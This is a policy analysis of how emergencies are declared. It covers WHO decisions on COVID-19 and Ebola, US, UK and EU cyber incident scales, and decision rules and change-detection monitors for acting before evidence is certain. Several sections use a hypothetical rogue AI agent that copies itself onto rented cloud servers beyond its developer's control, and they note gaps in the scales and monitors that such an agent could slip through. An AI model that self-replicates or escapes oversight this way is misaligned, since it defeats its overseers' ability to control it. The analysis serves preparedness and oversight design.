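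The Panel's findings weaken the case that declaring a week earlier would have made a large difference. Declaring an emergency on 22 January would have given governments eight more days, but most made little use of the six weeks between the actual declaration and 11 March. Some of the fastest governments did not need a declaration. Taiwan, for example, began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December, the day the WHO first learned of the outbreak.

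The effect of declarations on funding is similarly hard to measure, because an outbreak usually gets worse just before the WHO declares an emergency. A week after the Kivu declaration in July 2019, the World Bank announced up to $300 million for the response. But the British government had pledged up to £50 million two days *before* the declaration, just after the case in Goma, and that case could explain both pledges. In West Africa the largest commitments came later still. On 16 September 2014, more than five weeks after the declaration, President Obama announced that he would send 3,000 troops, when cases were growing rapidly.

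Steven Hoffman and Sarah Silverberg compared the responses to H1N1, Ebola in West Africa and Zika in *Delays in Global Disease Outbreak Responses* (2018). They concluded that slow mobilisation caused more of the delay than poor surveillance. The world seemed to respond faster when a disease was new or had infected US citizens, but not when an outbreak was more severe. Three cases cannot establish a general rule, and they offered their explanations as hypotheses. Still, their comparison gives little support to the idea that governments simply respond to the WHO's level of alarm.

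The declaration of May 2026 released some money quickly, but not much. In WHO remarks on 20 May, three days after the declaration, Tedros said he had approved another $3.4 million from the WHO's contingency fund, bringing the total to $3.9 million. On 5 June, 19 days after the declaration, the WHO and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) launched a response plan that asked donors for $518 million. In November, Daily Sabah's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains international emergency* reported funding shortages and strikes by health workers, some of whom had reportedly gone unpaid since August.

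The same declaration covered Uganda and the DRC, but their outbreaks went very differently. Uganda had 20 confirmed cases by 24 June, including contacts and health workers infected inside the country. It declared its outbreak over on 28 July, according to *Ebola Virus Disease in the Era of One Health and Global Preparedness*. Uganda probably benefited from finding its first cases early, in a capital city where health workers could trace contacts safely. In the DRC, the virus spread for a long time before it was detected, in a region at war.

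### How the Bundibugyo virus spread before the declaration

A laboratory confirmed the Bundibugyo virus on 15 May 2026, and Tedros declared an emergency two days later. That last step would be hard to speed up much. But in August the WHO's regional director for Africa, Mohamed Janabi, announced that genetic sequencing showed the virus had been spreading since February. He said some early cases had been mistaken for malaria and typhoid, according to Associated Press' *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026).

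The outbreak's exact start date is uncertain. *The 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* names a volunteer health worker who fell ill on 24 April as the probable first case, but sequencing indicates that the outbreak began much earlier. A genomic analysis by the DRC's national biomedical institute and its partners put the common ancestor of the sampled viruses in mid-March, with a plausible range from February to April. The outbreak could still have started in February, because the first infection can predate the sampled viruses' common ancestor.

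*Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* reports that BEACON, an open-access surveillance programme, picked up four clusters of illness compatible with viral haemorrhagic fever in March and April, across a region spanning the DRC, Uganda, Burundi and South Sudan. Many diseases can look like haemorrhagic fever at first, so these reports were a reason to investigate but not yet proof of an epidemic.

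Congolese officials began to worry about Ebola in mid-April, according to WXXI News' *Ebola testing has improved in DRC, but still isn't nearly enough* (2026). The laboratory in Bunia, the capital of Ituri, tested the first samples on 30 April with a GeneXpert machine. The results were negative, as were those of further tests in May. The machine was working as intended, but its Ebola test detects the common Zaire species of the virus and cannot detect Bundibugyo. Officials then sent samples to Kinshasa, where the national institute found the virus with a broader test.

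The detection lag, up to when local officials first suspected Ebola, was therefore about two months. The decision lag was about another month, most of it spent waiting for a test that could identify the virus. The declaration came two days after confirmation.

The genomic analysis also estimated that the epidemic was doubling every 11.7 days, with a range of 6.8 to 17.5 days, which gives a rough idea of how much it grew during each delay. At the central estimate, it would have grown by about 13% in the two days after confirmation and almost sixfold in the month between mid-April and mid-May. At the slowest rate in the range, it would still have more than tripled in that month. The samples came from May and June, so the rate in April may have been different.

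By the same reckoning, Tedros prevented very little spread by declaring the emergency two days before the committee met. Sending the first samples to Kinshasa in April could have mattered much more, and it required no declaration. It would have been a no-regret measure, since a broader test would have been useful whichever disease the patients had. Jennifer Nuzzo, an epidemiologist at Brown University, stresses in *Known pathogen, unprepared system* (2026) that scientists had known of the Bundibugyo virus for nearly two decades and that tests for it existed. The difficulty was getting those tests to the places that needed them.

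The false negatives also show how a test can mislead officials about an event it cannot detect. A negative GeneXpert result ruled out only the Zaire species, while health workers were still dying from an unidentified cause. Monitoring software that recognises only familiar kinds of AI misbehaviour could falsely reassure officials in the same way.

### How the outbreak developed

The epidemic grew quickly after the declaration. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 515 confirmed cases in the DRC by 6 June. WHO's August count was 5,794, and a later update gives 8,728 by 6 October. dpa-AFX's *Ebola Death Toll In DR Congo Crosses 6,000* (2026) reports 12,254 cases and more than 6,000 deaths by 30 November. By then the disease had reached 69 health zones in eight provinces.

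It had become the second-largest Ebola outbreak ever recorded, after the one in West Africa, which infected more than 28,600 people and killed over 11,000. Cases and deaths in the first six months rose at about twice the West African rate. Some forecasts were still too high. In June the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected that there could be 20,000 cases by August, but laboratories had confirmed less than a third of that number by the end of August. Many infections probably went unconfirmed, so the forecast may have been more accurate than the confirmed count suggests.

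Health workers could not contain the disease with the people and access they had. *Characteristics and Monitoring of the 2026 Outbreak of Ebola Disease* (Kabasele, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reported that the response was missing its targets for case alerts, contact tracing, laboratory testing, isolation and safe burials. The war made this harder. In November an armed attack on one town killed 66 civilians, and health workers lost track of more than 1,000 people who had been in contact with patients.

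In a joint statement on 15 November, reproduced in allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026), international agencies reported that responders had controlled most of the early epicentres and that new cases in Bunia had halved. The number of laboratories able to test for the virus had risen from two to more than two dozen. But there were still 400 to 500 new cases a week, and two-thirds of confirmed deaths were happening outside treatment centres, which meant health workers were finding many patients too late.

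The virus also kept crossing borders. A traveller took it to Kenya, where nine people fell ill and two died, and Nigeria reported one imported case (both figures are from Nigerian Tribune's *Ebola kills 70% of infected under-five children, WHO raises alarm*). The committee met for a third time on 17 November and advised Tedros to maintain the emergency, which he did. At the start of December, trials of two experimental vaccines were about to begin.

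### Judging the decisions without their outcomes

It is fairer to judge a declaration by the information that the decision-maker had, or could easily have obtained, than by what happened next. Judged by outcomes, the H1N1 declaration was an overreaction because most patients recovered, and the Bundibugyo declaration was a failure because thousands died. But Chan and Tedros had to decide before they knew any of this. An official who declares an emergency whenever there is a one-in-five chance of disaster will appear to have been wrong four times out of five, even if she estimates the chances perfectly.

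Chan's decision in April 2009 passes this test. A new virus was spreading in two countries and might have been killing young adults in Mexico. Waiting another week to study it could have done serious harm if the virus had proved as dangerous as it first appeared. A fairer criticism of the WHO is that it failed to explain in the following months that the pandemic was less severe than many people had feared.

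The clearest case of the WHO declaring too late is the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. By June 2014 it knew that Ebola was spreading in three countries, and experienced doctors were telling it that they could not cope. Better surveillance would have helped between December 2013, when the first person fell ill, and March, but not in June, when the WHO was unwilling to declare an emergency despite what it knew.

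The Kivu refusals are easier to defend by their practical effects than by the wording of the Regulations. The outbreak ended in June 2020 after almost 3,500 cases, without a large epidemic in any neighbouring country. This does not prove that the committee was right to wait, because vaccination and local health teams may have prevented the spread it had risked. It also does not prove that an earlier declaration would have saved lives.

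The COVID-19 death toll makes a delay of eight days seem worse than it was. Reasonable experts disagreed on 22 January about whether to declare an emergency, when there were about ten known cases outside China. But they knew that the virus was spreading between people, that Chinese officials thought it serious enough to close off a city of eleven million, and that they could cancel an emergency later. The Panel had good grounds for preferring precaution, even without hindsight.

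The WHO could reasonably have decided either way on declaring an mpox emergency. Cases had fallen substantially by the time it ended the emergency in May 2023, but people at risk had also changed their behaviour and received vaccines, and nobody can say how much the declaration contributed. One clear advantage of the process was that Tedros had the authority to decide when the committee could not agree.

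In 2026 Tedros had good reason to suspect a large outbreak, and his declaration was not a bad decision just because more than 6,000 people died. The virus had been spreading for about three months by the time he had enough evidence to declare an emergency.

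## How do national cyber scales rank an incident, and what follows from the rank?

Cyber agencies handle far more incidents than the WHO does, and most cyber incidents are minor. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) counted 1,957 reports of cyberattacks in its 2024 annual review, of which 430 needed its support, according to IT Brew's *UK's CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025). Agencies therefore use severity scales to decide which incidents deserve senior officials' attention.

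### The US scale

The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016), known as PPD-41, defines a cyber incident as an event on a computer network that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the integrity, confidentiality or availability of computers, networks or information. US agencies adopted a six-level scale to go with the directive. Most of the levels refer to the same six interests: public health or safety, national security, economic security, foreign relations, civil liberties and public confidence. The wording below comes from the *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

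| Level | Name | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Emergency (black) | An "imminent threat" to wide-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the national government or American lives |
| 4 | Severe (red) | "Likely to result in a significant impact" on any of the six interests except public confidence |
| 3 | High (orange) | "Likely to result in a demonstrable impact" on any of the six |
| 2 | Medium (yellow) | "May impact" any of the six |
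| 1 | Low (green) | "Unlikely to impact" any of the six |
| 0 | Baseline (white) | "Unsubstantiated or inconsequential event" |

The scale combines probability and severity in a single number. Levels 1 to 3 differ mainly in how likely harm is, while harm at level 4 is as likely as at level 3 but more serious. This works well enough when an incident's likely effects are also its worst ones, but a small chance of a catastrophe has no obvious place on the scale. If officials thought an event had a 5% chance of disabling the national power grid and a 95% chance of having no effect, they could defend a rating of 1 because harm was unlikely, or 2 because it was possible.

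An incident at level 3 or above counts as a "significant cyber incident", and the government may form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, a temporary team of agencies that agrees on priorities and shares information. The senior committees of the National Security Council can order one, and so can the Cyber Response Group, a White House body that coordinates cyber policy. Any two agencies that regularly take part in that body can also request one. The government must form one if a significant incident affects infrastructure operators that the Secretary of Homeland Security has identified in advance because an attack on them could be catastrophic for a region or the country.

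PPD-41 divides the work among three lead agencies:

- The Department of Justice leads the threat response, mainly through the FBI. It investigates, collects evidence, identifies the attacker and looks for ways to disrupt the attack.
- The Department of Homeland Security leads the asset response, now through CISA. It helps victims to protect and repair their systems and warns others who may be at risk.
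- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support through its Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center.

A coordination group gives its members no new legal powers. Agencies keep control of their own people and equipment, and companies take part voluntarily. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2016) notes that technology companies are often best placed to share information and help with a large response. In the case of unexplained agents on three clouds, a coordination group could bring the three providers together with the FBI, but it could not order the providers to disconnect anyone.

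In 2021, Congress created a power closer to an emergency declaration through the Cyber Response and Recovery Act. The Secretary of Homeland Security can declare a significant incident that has happened or is about to happen if other resources are probably insufficient to deal with it. The declaration opens a dedicated fund and lapses after 120 days unless the Secretary renews it. A rating of 3 may inform the Secretary's decision but does not open the fund by itself.

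PPD-41 still appears to be in force, although President Trump ordered a review of all national preparedness and response policies in March 2025. CISA released a draft update of the plan for carrying out the directive, the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), for public comment, but no final version seems to have replaced the 2016 plan.

The draft would start some coordination at level 2 and would also change who rates an incident. Under the 2016 plan, three federal cyber centres jointly assess severity. The draft would instead require the agencies in the Cyber Response Group to reach a consensus, and the National Security Council would decide if they could not. Having someone to settle disagreements is an improvement, but the group includes more than a dozen bodies, according to the White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016).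 Waiting for all of them to agree could lengthen the decision lag.

### Scoring an incident

PPD-41's six levels describe severity in words but do not explain how to measure it. *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019), a policy brief from the University of Maryland, criticises PPD-41 for this and proposes an index based on an incident's scope, magnitude and duration. Of 3,900 reported denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic, only 5 scored high enough on the index to be a priority for prevention and possibly warrant government involvement.

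CISA uses a different method, the National Cyber Incident Scoring System, to give incidents a score from 0 to 100. It has eight categories:

1. Functional impact: how far the incident has disrupted services.
2. Information impact: what data the victim has lost.
3. Recoverability: how predictable recovery is, and whether it is possible at all.
4. Location of observed activity: how close the intruder has come to critical systems.
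5. Observed activity: how far the attack has progressed.
6. Actor characterization: what kind of attacker is responsible.
7. Cross-sector dependency: how much other industries rely on the victim's sector.
8. Potential impact: how badly the country would suffer if the victim lost all service.

Each answer has a score and each category has a weight. *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region* describes the result as a weighted arithmetic mean:

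score = (weight 1 × answer 1 + … + weight 8 × answer 8) ÷ sum of the weights

The score places the incident in a priority band. The bands have the same names as the six levels, except that CISA splits the baseline into "minor" and "negligible", so there are seven bands.

A federal civilian agency must notify CISA within an hour of its security team identifying an incident, even if the details are incomplete, and CISA returns a rating within another hour. If the rating is High, CISA suggests that the agency designate the incident as "major", which requires the agency to tell Congress within seven days. But the guidelines treat reports from private companies as voluntary, so these deadlines might never apply to an incident at an AI developer.

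Suppose an AI agent has copied itself onto rented servers at three cloud providers but has not yet damaged anything. The public can try scoring such an incident with the *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* from US-CERT, now part of CISA. The demo's settings are illustrative and differ from those the government uses, and US-CERT advises organisations to choose their own settings.

The example below uses simple settings, chosen only for illustration. All eight categories have equal weight. Where CISA or others have published a list of possible answers, the mildest answer scores 0, the most serious scores 100, and the rest are evenly spaced. The last three categories have no such list, so their scores are rough guesses.

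| Category | Reassuring guesses | Middle guesses | Alarming guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | 14 (no impact to services) | 14 | 14 |
| Location | 17 (business network) | 17 | 17 |
| Observed activity | 0 (preparation) | 67 (presence) | 67 (presence) |
| Information impact | 0 (none) | 14 (loss suspected) | 86 (core credentials stolen) |
| Recoverability | 0 (predictable) | 67 (unpredictable) | 100 (impossible) |
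| Actor characterization | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Cross-sector dependency | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Potential impact | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| **Score** | **10** | **41** | **67** |

Officials would know only the answers in the first two rows, which stay the same throughout, and would have to guess the rest. Renting servers might be preparation for an attack, or the agent might already have access to somebody else's network. Recovery is easy if investigators have found every copy of the agent and may be impossible if they have not. Nobody yet knows whose agent it is.

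The same known facts could therefore produce a score of 10 or 67. The 100-point scale has seven bands averaging about 14 points each, so the difference is about four average bands. The weights matter less in this example. Tripling the weight of functional impact would lower the middle score from 41 to 36.

Because the score is an average, several mild answers can also outweigh an alarming one. With equal weights, no single category can change the score by more than 12.5 points. If officials were certain they could never remove the agent, but all their other answers were reassuring, the score would be only 23.

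The demonstration tool counts an unanswered category as 0, and US-CERT warns that the score is inaccurate until the user has answered everything. If officials left the last three categories blank because they did not know the answers, the middle score would fall from 41 to 22. In practice, CISA's analysts assess those three, which should prevent this mistake, but they still have to guess.

Another problem, which the security firm LIFARS (2018) pointed out, is that the scoring system did not account for several simultaneous compromises, though LIFARS thought people could correct for this. Each of the three cloud providers might report a small problem that deserved a low score. PPD-41 allows officials to treat related incidents as one significant incident, but someone has to notice that they are related.

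### The UK and EU approaches

The UK's scale also has six levels, but they run from category 1, the most serious, to category 6. Only the NCSC and law enforcement may assign a category, according to the NCSC's *Categorising UK cyber incidents*. A category 1 incident, or "national cyber emergency", is an attack that causes sustained disruption to essential services or affects national security, with severe economic or social consequences or loss of life. Ministers then lead the response. The NCSC provides remote analysis and on-site support at category 3, and local police usually deal with category 6, according to ITPro's *NCSC unveils new cyber attack classification system*, published when the scale launched in 2018.

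The lower UK categories depend largely on who is at risk. A "considerable risk" to essential services belongs in category 3, even if the attack has not yet caused harm. "Preliminary indications" of activity against a large organisation belong in category 5, which the police normally handle. The agent on rented servers could fit either description, so whether the country's main cyber agency took charge would depend on an analyst's opinion of what the agent might do next.

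The UK also has a scale based on financial losses. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent body, rates events from 1 to 5 according to their total cost and how many organisations lost at least £1,000, IT Brew reports. In October 2025, about seven weeks after the cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover began, the centre put it in category 3 and estimated its cost at £1.9 billion. A rating like this can help insurers and historians, but it comes too late to trigger an emergency response.

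The European Union's blueprint for managing cyber crises, a recommendation to member states adopted in June 2025, uses legal definitions rather than numbered levels. An incident is "large-scale" if it causes more disruption than a member state can handle, or has a significant impact on at least two member states. It becomes a crisis if it also stops the internal market from working properly or seriously threatens public safety in several countries.

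Under the blueprint, national computer emergency teams share technical information, and a network of national crisis authorities called EU-CyCLONe coordinates operations and advises political leaders. If the crisis needs a political response, the member state holding the presidency of the Council of the EU can activate the Council's general crisis arrangements. None of this requires a human attacker, so an incident caused by an AI system could qualify. But a large-scale incident must involve disruption or impact that has already begun, so an agent that had only copied itself would probably not count as one.

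### SolarWinds and Costa Rica

On 13 December 2020, the security company FireEye revealed that intruders had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, network-management software made by the Texas company SolarWinds. Three days later, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced that they had formed a coordination group under PPD-41.

The agencies had strong evidence of an intrusion but knew little about its extent. FireEye had analysed the malicious code, and officials knew that intruders had entered federal networks. SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 customers had installed an affected update. Investigators later established that the intruders had exploited their access at about 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

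They also had no public attribution. US agencies first said the intruders were "likely Russian in origin" on 5 January 2021, and the government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service in April. The intruders had caused no known destruction, because they were mainly stealing information, but their access to government networks was enough to make serious harm likely.

The most forceful early measure came on the evening of 13 December, when CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect affected Orion products or switch them off. CISA used a separate legal power that did not depend on the coordination group. It could act before anyone knew how many agencies the intruders had entered because the affected software was easy to identify. An equally precise order would be much harder to write for a rogue AI that could move between ordinary servers.

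SolarWinds had begun distributing the compromised updates in March 2020, so the attack went undetected for about nine months. Forming the coordination group on the day of FireEye's announcement would have saved only a few days.

Costa Rica declared an emergency on very different evidence. In mid-April 2022, the criminal group Conti attacked the country's finance ministry with ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The ministry shut down its tax and customs systems on 18 April, and importers and exporters had to switch to paper forms. The attack spread to other public bodies. Conti claimed responsibility, demanded $10 million and began to publish stolen data when the government refused to pay.

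President Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency on 8 May, 20 days after the systems went down. By then the government had confirmed serious harm and knew who the attackers were, so there was almost no risk of a false alarm. He used a general emergency law, normally applied to floods, earthquakes and other disasters, to let public bodies spend money and sign contracts faster.

Chaves declared the emergency on the day he took office. His predecessor, Carlos Alvarado, had known for weeks that the customs system was down, so the change of government probably explains the 20-day wait better than any new information does. The declaration could not immediately secure vulnerable systems. On 31 May a different ransomware attack hit the public health service, and hospitals had to switch off their computers.

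### What a rogue AI would change

PPD-41's definition of a cyber incident covers any event that jeopardizes networks, with or without a human attacker, and the directive mentions malfunctions and human error as other dangers to them. Officials would have more difficulty rating and responding to an incident with no human attacker.

Both the US levels and the scoring system give weight to who is responsible. *A Cyberattack Severity Classification Framework for the Republic of Korea*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the attacker's intent among the criteria behind the US levels. Intent is a useful clue with people, since a spy usually wants to stay hidden and an extortionist wants to be paid, but it is a poor guide to the danger from an AI system, which could cause great damage while pursuing a trivial goal. The Amazon agent, for example, caused an outage while trying to fix a bug.

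The response is also designed for an adversary whom investigators can identify and governments can pressure. Tracing a rogue AI to its developer might help engineers understand how it works, but pressuring the developer would not stop it.

An agent could avoid meeting the definition of a cyber incident for some time. If it paid for its servers with money it had earned, it might not endanger the security of any cloud provider's systems or data. The clearest victim might be its developer, if the agent had copied the developer's model without permission. Under the scoring system, that copying would be a breach of proprietary information, the same category as the theft of any other trade secret.

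The scoring system's measures of future harm are based on the victim. "Potential impact" is the harm to the country if the affected organisation lost all service, which officials can estimate for an electricity company or a large cloud provider. An agent hidden at a small hosting company would score low in this category, however capable it was. CISA's "loss of control" option refers to an operator losing a critical system, not to whether anyone controls an AI.

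None of the eight categories measures how fast an incident is growing. All else being equal, an agent that has been on 100 servers for a month would get the same score as one that spread from one server to 100 in the past hour. Officials can rate the incident again as it spreads, but they would have to choose to. If each new rating also required a dozen agencies to agree, it could be out of date by the time they did.

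A specialised scale for AI incidents could correct some of these problems, and the US framework allows for one. CISA's draft describes the six levels as a baseline for more specialised scales, and many of the agencies responsible for particular industries have already written their own. AI is not one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors assigned to those agencies, so it is unclear who would write its scale. The scale could take into account how fast an agent is copying itself and whether anyone can still shut it down. It could also give some events a minimum rating, much as the WHO requires states to report even a single case of smallpox. An AI system copying itself outside its developer's control could then start at level 3, even if it had not yet damaged anything.

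## What does it cost to wait for certainty?

Officials who cannot tell whether an incident deserves a score of 10 or 67 will want more evidence before they act. Gathering it takes time, and an AI agent that is copying itself may do more damage each day. Whether the evidence is worth waiting for depends mainly on how fast the damage grows and how soon officials can get the evidence.

### A basic decision rule

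Suppose the officials dealing with unexplained agents on three clouds had to choose, once and for all, between cutting off the accounts and leaving them alone. If the agents are harmless, cutting them off costs C, including disruption to lawful customers and less visible damage such as lost public trust. If the agents are a rogue AI, cutting them off prevents a loss of B, net of the cost of the response. The dollar amounts, probabilities and growth rates in this example and those that build on it are illustrative.

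Call the probability of a rogue AI p. Acting gains B with probability p and wastes C with probability 1 − p, so on average it pays when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C ÷ (C + B)

If a false alarm costs $2bn (C) and acting in a real emergency saves $98bn (B), officials should act whenever the probability of an emergency exceeds 2%. If they always acted at exactly 2%, they would raise an average of 49 false alarms for every real emergency. Those false alarms would cost $98bn, the same amount saved in the real emergency, so officials would break even. At any higher probability, acting would save more than it cost on average.

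The usual argument for acting on weak evidence of a grave threat holds when officials can decide only once, but they can usually wait and decide later.

### When more evidence is on its way

If the truth will emerge after T days, the cost of waiting for it is only the extra damage done in that time. Suppose containing the agents today would limit the damage to $1bn, and this figure doubles every three days. Waiting three days for a definite answer would then raise the damage to $2bn, so the delay would cost $1bn.

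Waiting three days saves the $2bn cost of the response only if the agents turn out to be harmless. If they turn out to be rogue, the officials pay the $2bn anyway, and the delay causes $1bn of extra damage. Acting now is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of a rogue AI is above 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or 67%.

The general rule has the same form as before, with the extra loss D in place of B:

p > C ÷ (C + D), where D = L × (2^(T/d) − 1)

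L is the damage if officials act today and d is the doubling time. With L at $1bn, d at three days and C at $2bn, the threshold falls steeply as the wait gets longer:

| Days until the truth is known | Damage added by waiting | Act now if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.26bn | 88% |
| 3 | $1bn | 67% |
| 6 | $3bn | 40% |
| 9 | $7bn | 22% |
| 15 | $31bn | 6% |
| 20 | $101bn | 2% |

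An official who thinks there is a 10% chance of a rogue AI should wait if forensic work will settle the question in three days, but act at once if it will take 15. The basic rule's threshold of 2% is about right in this case only if the work would take 20 days.

Faster diagnosis lets officials wait for stronger evidence. If a laboratory or a developer can cut the wait for a diagnosis from 15 days to three, officials can safely wait those three days before acting on many weak suspicions, and they will raise fewer false alarms.

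Officials rarely know exactly how long an answer will take. Suppose investigators think they have an even chance of finishing in three days, but will otherwise need 15. If officials commit to waiting for the result, delay adds an average of $16bn in damage, and they should act now if the probability is above 11%. The average wait is nine days, but planning for nine days would give a threshold of 22%, because it understates the damage a 15-day wait would do.

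Officials can do better by setting a deadline. If they resolve to act on the third day unless investigators have cleared the agents by then, they avoid the worst of the damage and still have an even chance of avoiding a false alarm. Waiting then makes sense at any probability up to 50%. The deadline helps only if officials keep to it, and they may be tempted to extend it because each extra day will seem like a small delay.

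Each further day costs more than the last. At the start, one more day adds $0.26bn, so officials should wait for an answer that is a day away unless they are already 88% sure. By the fifteenth day, the damage has reached $32bn and another day would add more than $8bn, so even an official who is only 20% sure should not wait another day.

### How evidence accumulates

Evidence usually arrives in pieces, and officials have to decide after each one whether they have enough. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a standard method for this problem during the Second World War, when the US military wanted to test munitions without using up more than necessary. His sequential test compares two explanations by calculating how much more likely each new observation would be under one than under the other.

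Officials who think there is a 1% chance of a rogue AI put the odds at 1 to 99. Evidence that is four times as likely with a rogue AI as without one multiplies those odds by four, to 4 to 99. A second piece of evidence of the same strength raises them to 16 to 99, and a third to 64 to 99, which is a probability of 39%.

If such evidence arrives once a day, the odds become even after 3.3 days and reach 99 to 1, or 99% certainty, after 6.6. If each day's evidence multiplies the odds by only 1.5, even odds take 11.3 days, and getting from there to 99 to 1 takes another 11.3. An AI population that doubles every three days would grow about 14-fold in those second 11.3 days, but would only slightly more than double in the 3.3 days that the same step takes with the stronger evidence.

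The harm from waiting for near-certainty can therefore be slight or disastrous, depending on the quality of the evidence. With weak daily evidence, an official who insists on 99% would be accepting 14 times as many agents in return for the extra confidence. She might still defend her threshold as ordinary caution, since courts and scientists often want more than even odds.

These figures assume that each piece of evidence is independent. If three cloud providers report the same suspicious login because they subscribe to the same threat feed, officials have one piece of evidence and should multiply the odds only once. Multiplying three times would make them far too confident.

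Wald's test measures how many times more likely the observations are if the AI is rogue than if it is not. Officials act if this ratio rises above an upper limit, stand down if it falls below a lower one, and otherwise keep looking. To keep the chances of a false alarm and of missing a rogue AI to about 1% each, the limits have to be roughly 99 and 1/99. No other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

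With a 1% error rate, passing the upper limit multiplies the odds by only about 99. If officials began at odds of 1 to 99, they would now have even odds. A rare event needs much stronger evidence than a common one to reach the same probability, and this applies to any alarm that a monitoring company advertises as 99% accurate.

The test also treats every observation as equally expensive. That suited an inspector testing shells, but in a growing emergency, waiting for a later observation allows more damage than waiting for an earlier one. Officials should therefore accept weaker evidence as the damage mounts.

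### Watching for a change

Before anyone suspects a particular system, a developer's monitoring team watches systems that normally behave well and has to notice when one starts to misbehave. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) credits Wald and the Russian mathematician Albert Shiryaev with its theoretical foundations.

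The team has to trade false alarms against delay. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) gives an example in which the average of a stream of data shifts partway through. One simple alarm rule took 60 samples to detect the shift, or two months if the samples were daily. A more sensitive rule would have raised a false alarm at the 112th sample.

A method called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", does better by adding up small hints. It keeps a running score, which rises when an observation fits the changed state better and falls when it fits the normal state better. The alarm goes off when the score passes a set level. The score never falls below zero, so months of good behaviour cannot hide a later week of bad behaviour.

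Here the usual measure of false alarms is the mean time to false alarm, which *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) defines as the average time a monitor runs before sounding an alarm when nothing is wrong. The statistician Lorden showed that when false alarms must be very rare, the CUSUM method comes close to the shortest worst-case delay that any method can achieve.

The delay in detecting a change grows with the logarithm of the mean time to false alarm, so making false alarms much rarer adds relatively little delay. If each day's evidence after the change multiplies the odds by four, a monitor that averages one false alarm every 1,000 days takes about five days to detect the change, and one that averages a false alarm every million days takes about ten.

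Large developers run many systems, so false alarms add up. A company with 1,000 monitors, each with one false alarm every 1,000 days, would have to deal with a false alarm every day. To reduce that to one every 1,000 days across the company, it would need to use the stricter setting of one every million days for each monitor. The extra five days would allow a population that doubles every three days to more than triple.

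Better evidence shortens the delay at any threshold. If the evidence multiplied the odds by only 1.5 a day, the monitor with a false alarm every 1,000 days would have a delay of about 17 days instead of five. Access to detailed logs could therefore matter more than the choice of threshold.

### What earlier action might have saved against COVID-19

Several groups have estimated how many lives governments could have saved by acting a week or two earlier in the first wave of COVID-19. Their estimates all rely on reconstructing the epidemic and then changing the dates on which governments acted.

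Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, modelled how the virus spread through care homes, hospitals and the wider community in England. They fitted the model to deaths, hospital admissions, virus tests and antibody surveys in seven regions. England locked down on 23 March 2020 and had an estimated 48,600 deaths by 1 July. In the model, locking down a week earlier reduced deaths to 25,600 (plausible range 15,900 to 38,400), and locking down a week later raised them to 132,800.

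England's one-week delay in locking down led to about 23,000 deaths, and a second week's delay would have led to about 84,000 more. Keeping the lockdown in place for two more weeks would have had a much smaller effect, preventing about 8,300 deaths by December.

Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022) thought complex models depended on too many uncertain assumptions, so in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* they used a simpler method, estimating growth directly from confirmed cases in England. Cases grew by about 21% a day at first and about 6% a day once voluntary social distancing took effect, then shrank by about 4% a day under lockdown.

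Arnold and colleagues then simulated introducing both the voluntary measures and the lockdown earlier. Starting one week earlier would have prevented 74% of confirmed cases and about 34,000 deaths by 1 June, while starting two weeks earlier would have prevented 93% of cases and about 43,000 deaths. The reductions in cases follow almost directly from the early growth rate. At 21% a day, cases multiply by 3.8 in seven days, so an epidemic without those seven days of growth would be about 26% as large.

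The estimate is simple enough to check easily, but it depends heavily on one assumption, that government measures ended the period of fast growth. Arnold and colleagues think this is reasonable because an epidemic is unlikely to slow naturally while most people can still catch the disease. However, people may start avoiding one another before the government tells them to.

In *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (2020), Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, used the dates of deaths and the usual time between infection and death to estimate when those infections occurred. He concluded that fatal infections were probably already declining before the full UK lockdown. In Sweden, which never imposed one, they began to decline only a day or two later. Large UK infection surveys later supported his reconstruction.

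If Wood is right, the compulsory lockdown did less to reverse the epidemic than Knock and colleagues believe. Their model allowed the trend in transmission to change only on the dates of key policy changes, so it could have misdated the turning point. Timing would still have mattered, because something made infections stop growing, and if people had changed their behaviour a week earlier, the peak would have been much lower.

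*Comparing the impact on COVID‐19 mortality of self‐imposed behavior change* tries to separate the effects of voluntary behaviour change and government restrictions in 13 countries. Spain had 23,467 deaths in the first 50 days of its epidemic. According to the model, it would have had about half as many (11,430) if people had changed their behaviour voluntarily two weeks earlier, and 3,487 if the government had locked the country down two weeks earlier.

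Estimates for other countries are broadly similar. In *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) fitted a model to county data on infections, deaths and people's movements, then simulated the same changes in transmission one or two weeks earlier. According to a preprint covered by the Miami Herald, starting a week earlier would have prevented about 36,000 deaths by 3 May 2020. Arnold and colleagues cite the study as finding that starting one week earlier would have prevented 54% of reported deaths, and two weeks earlier 89%.

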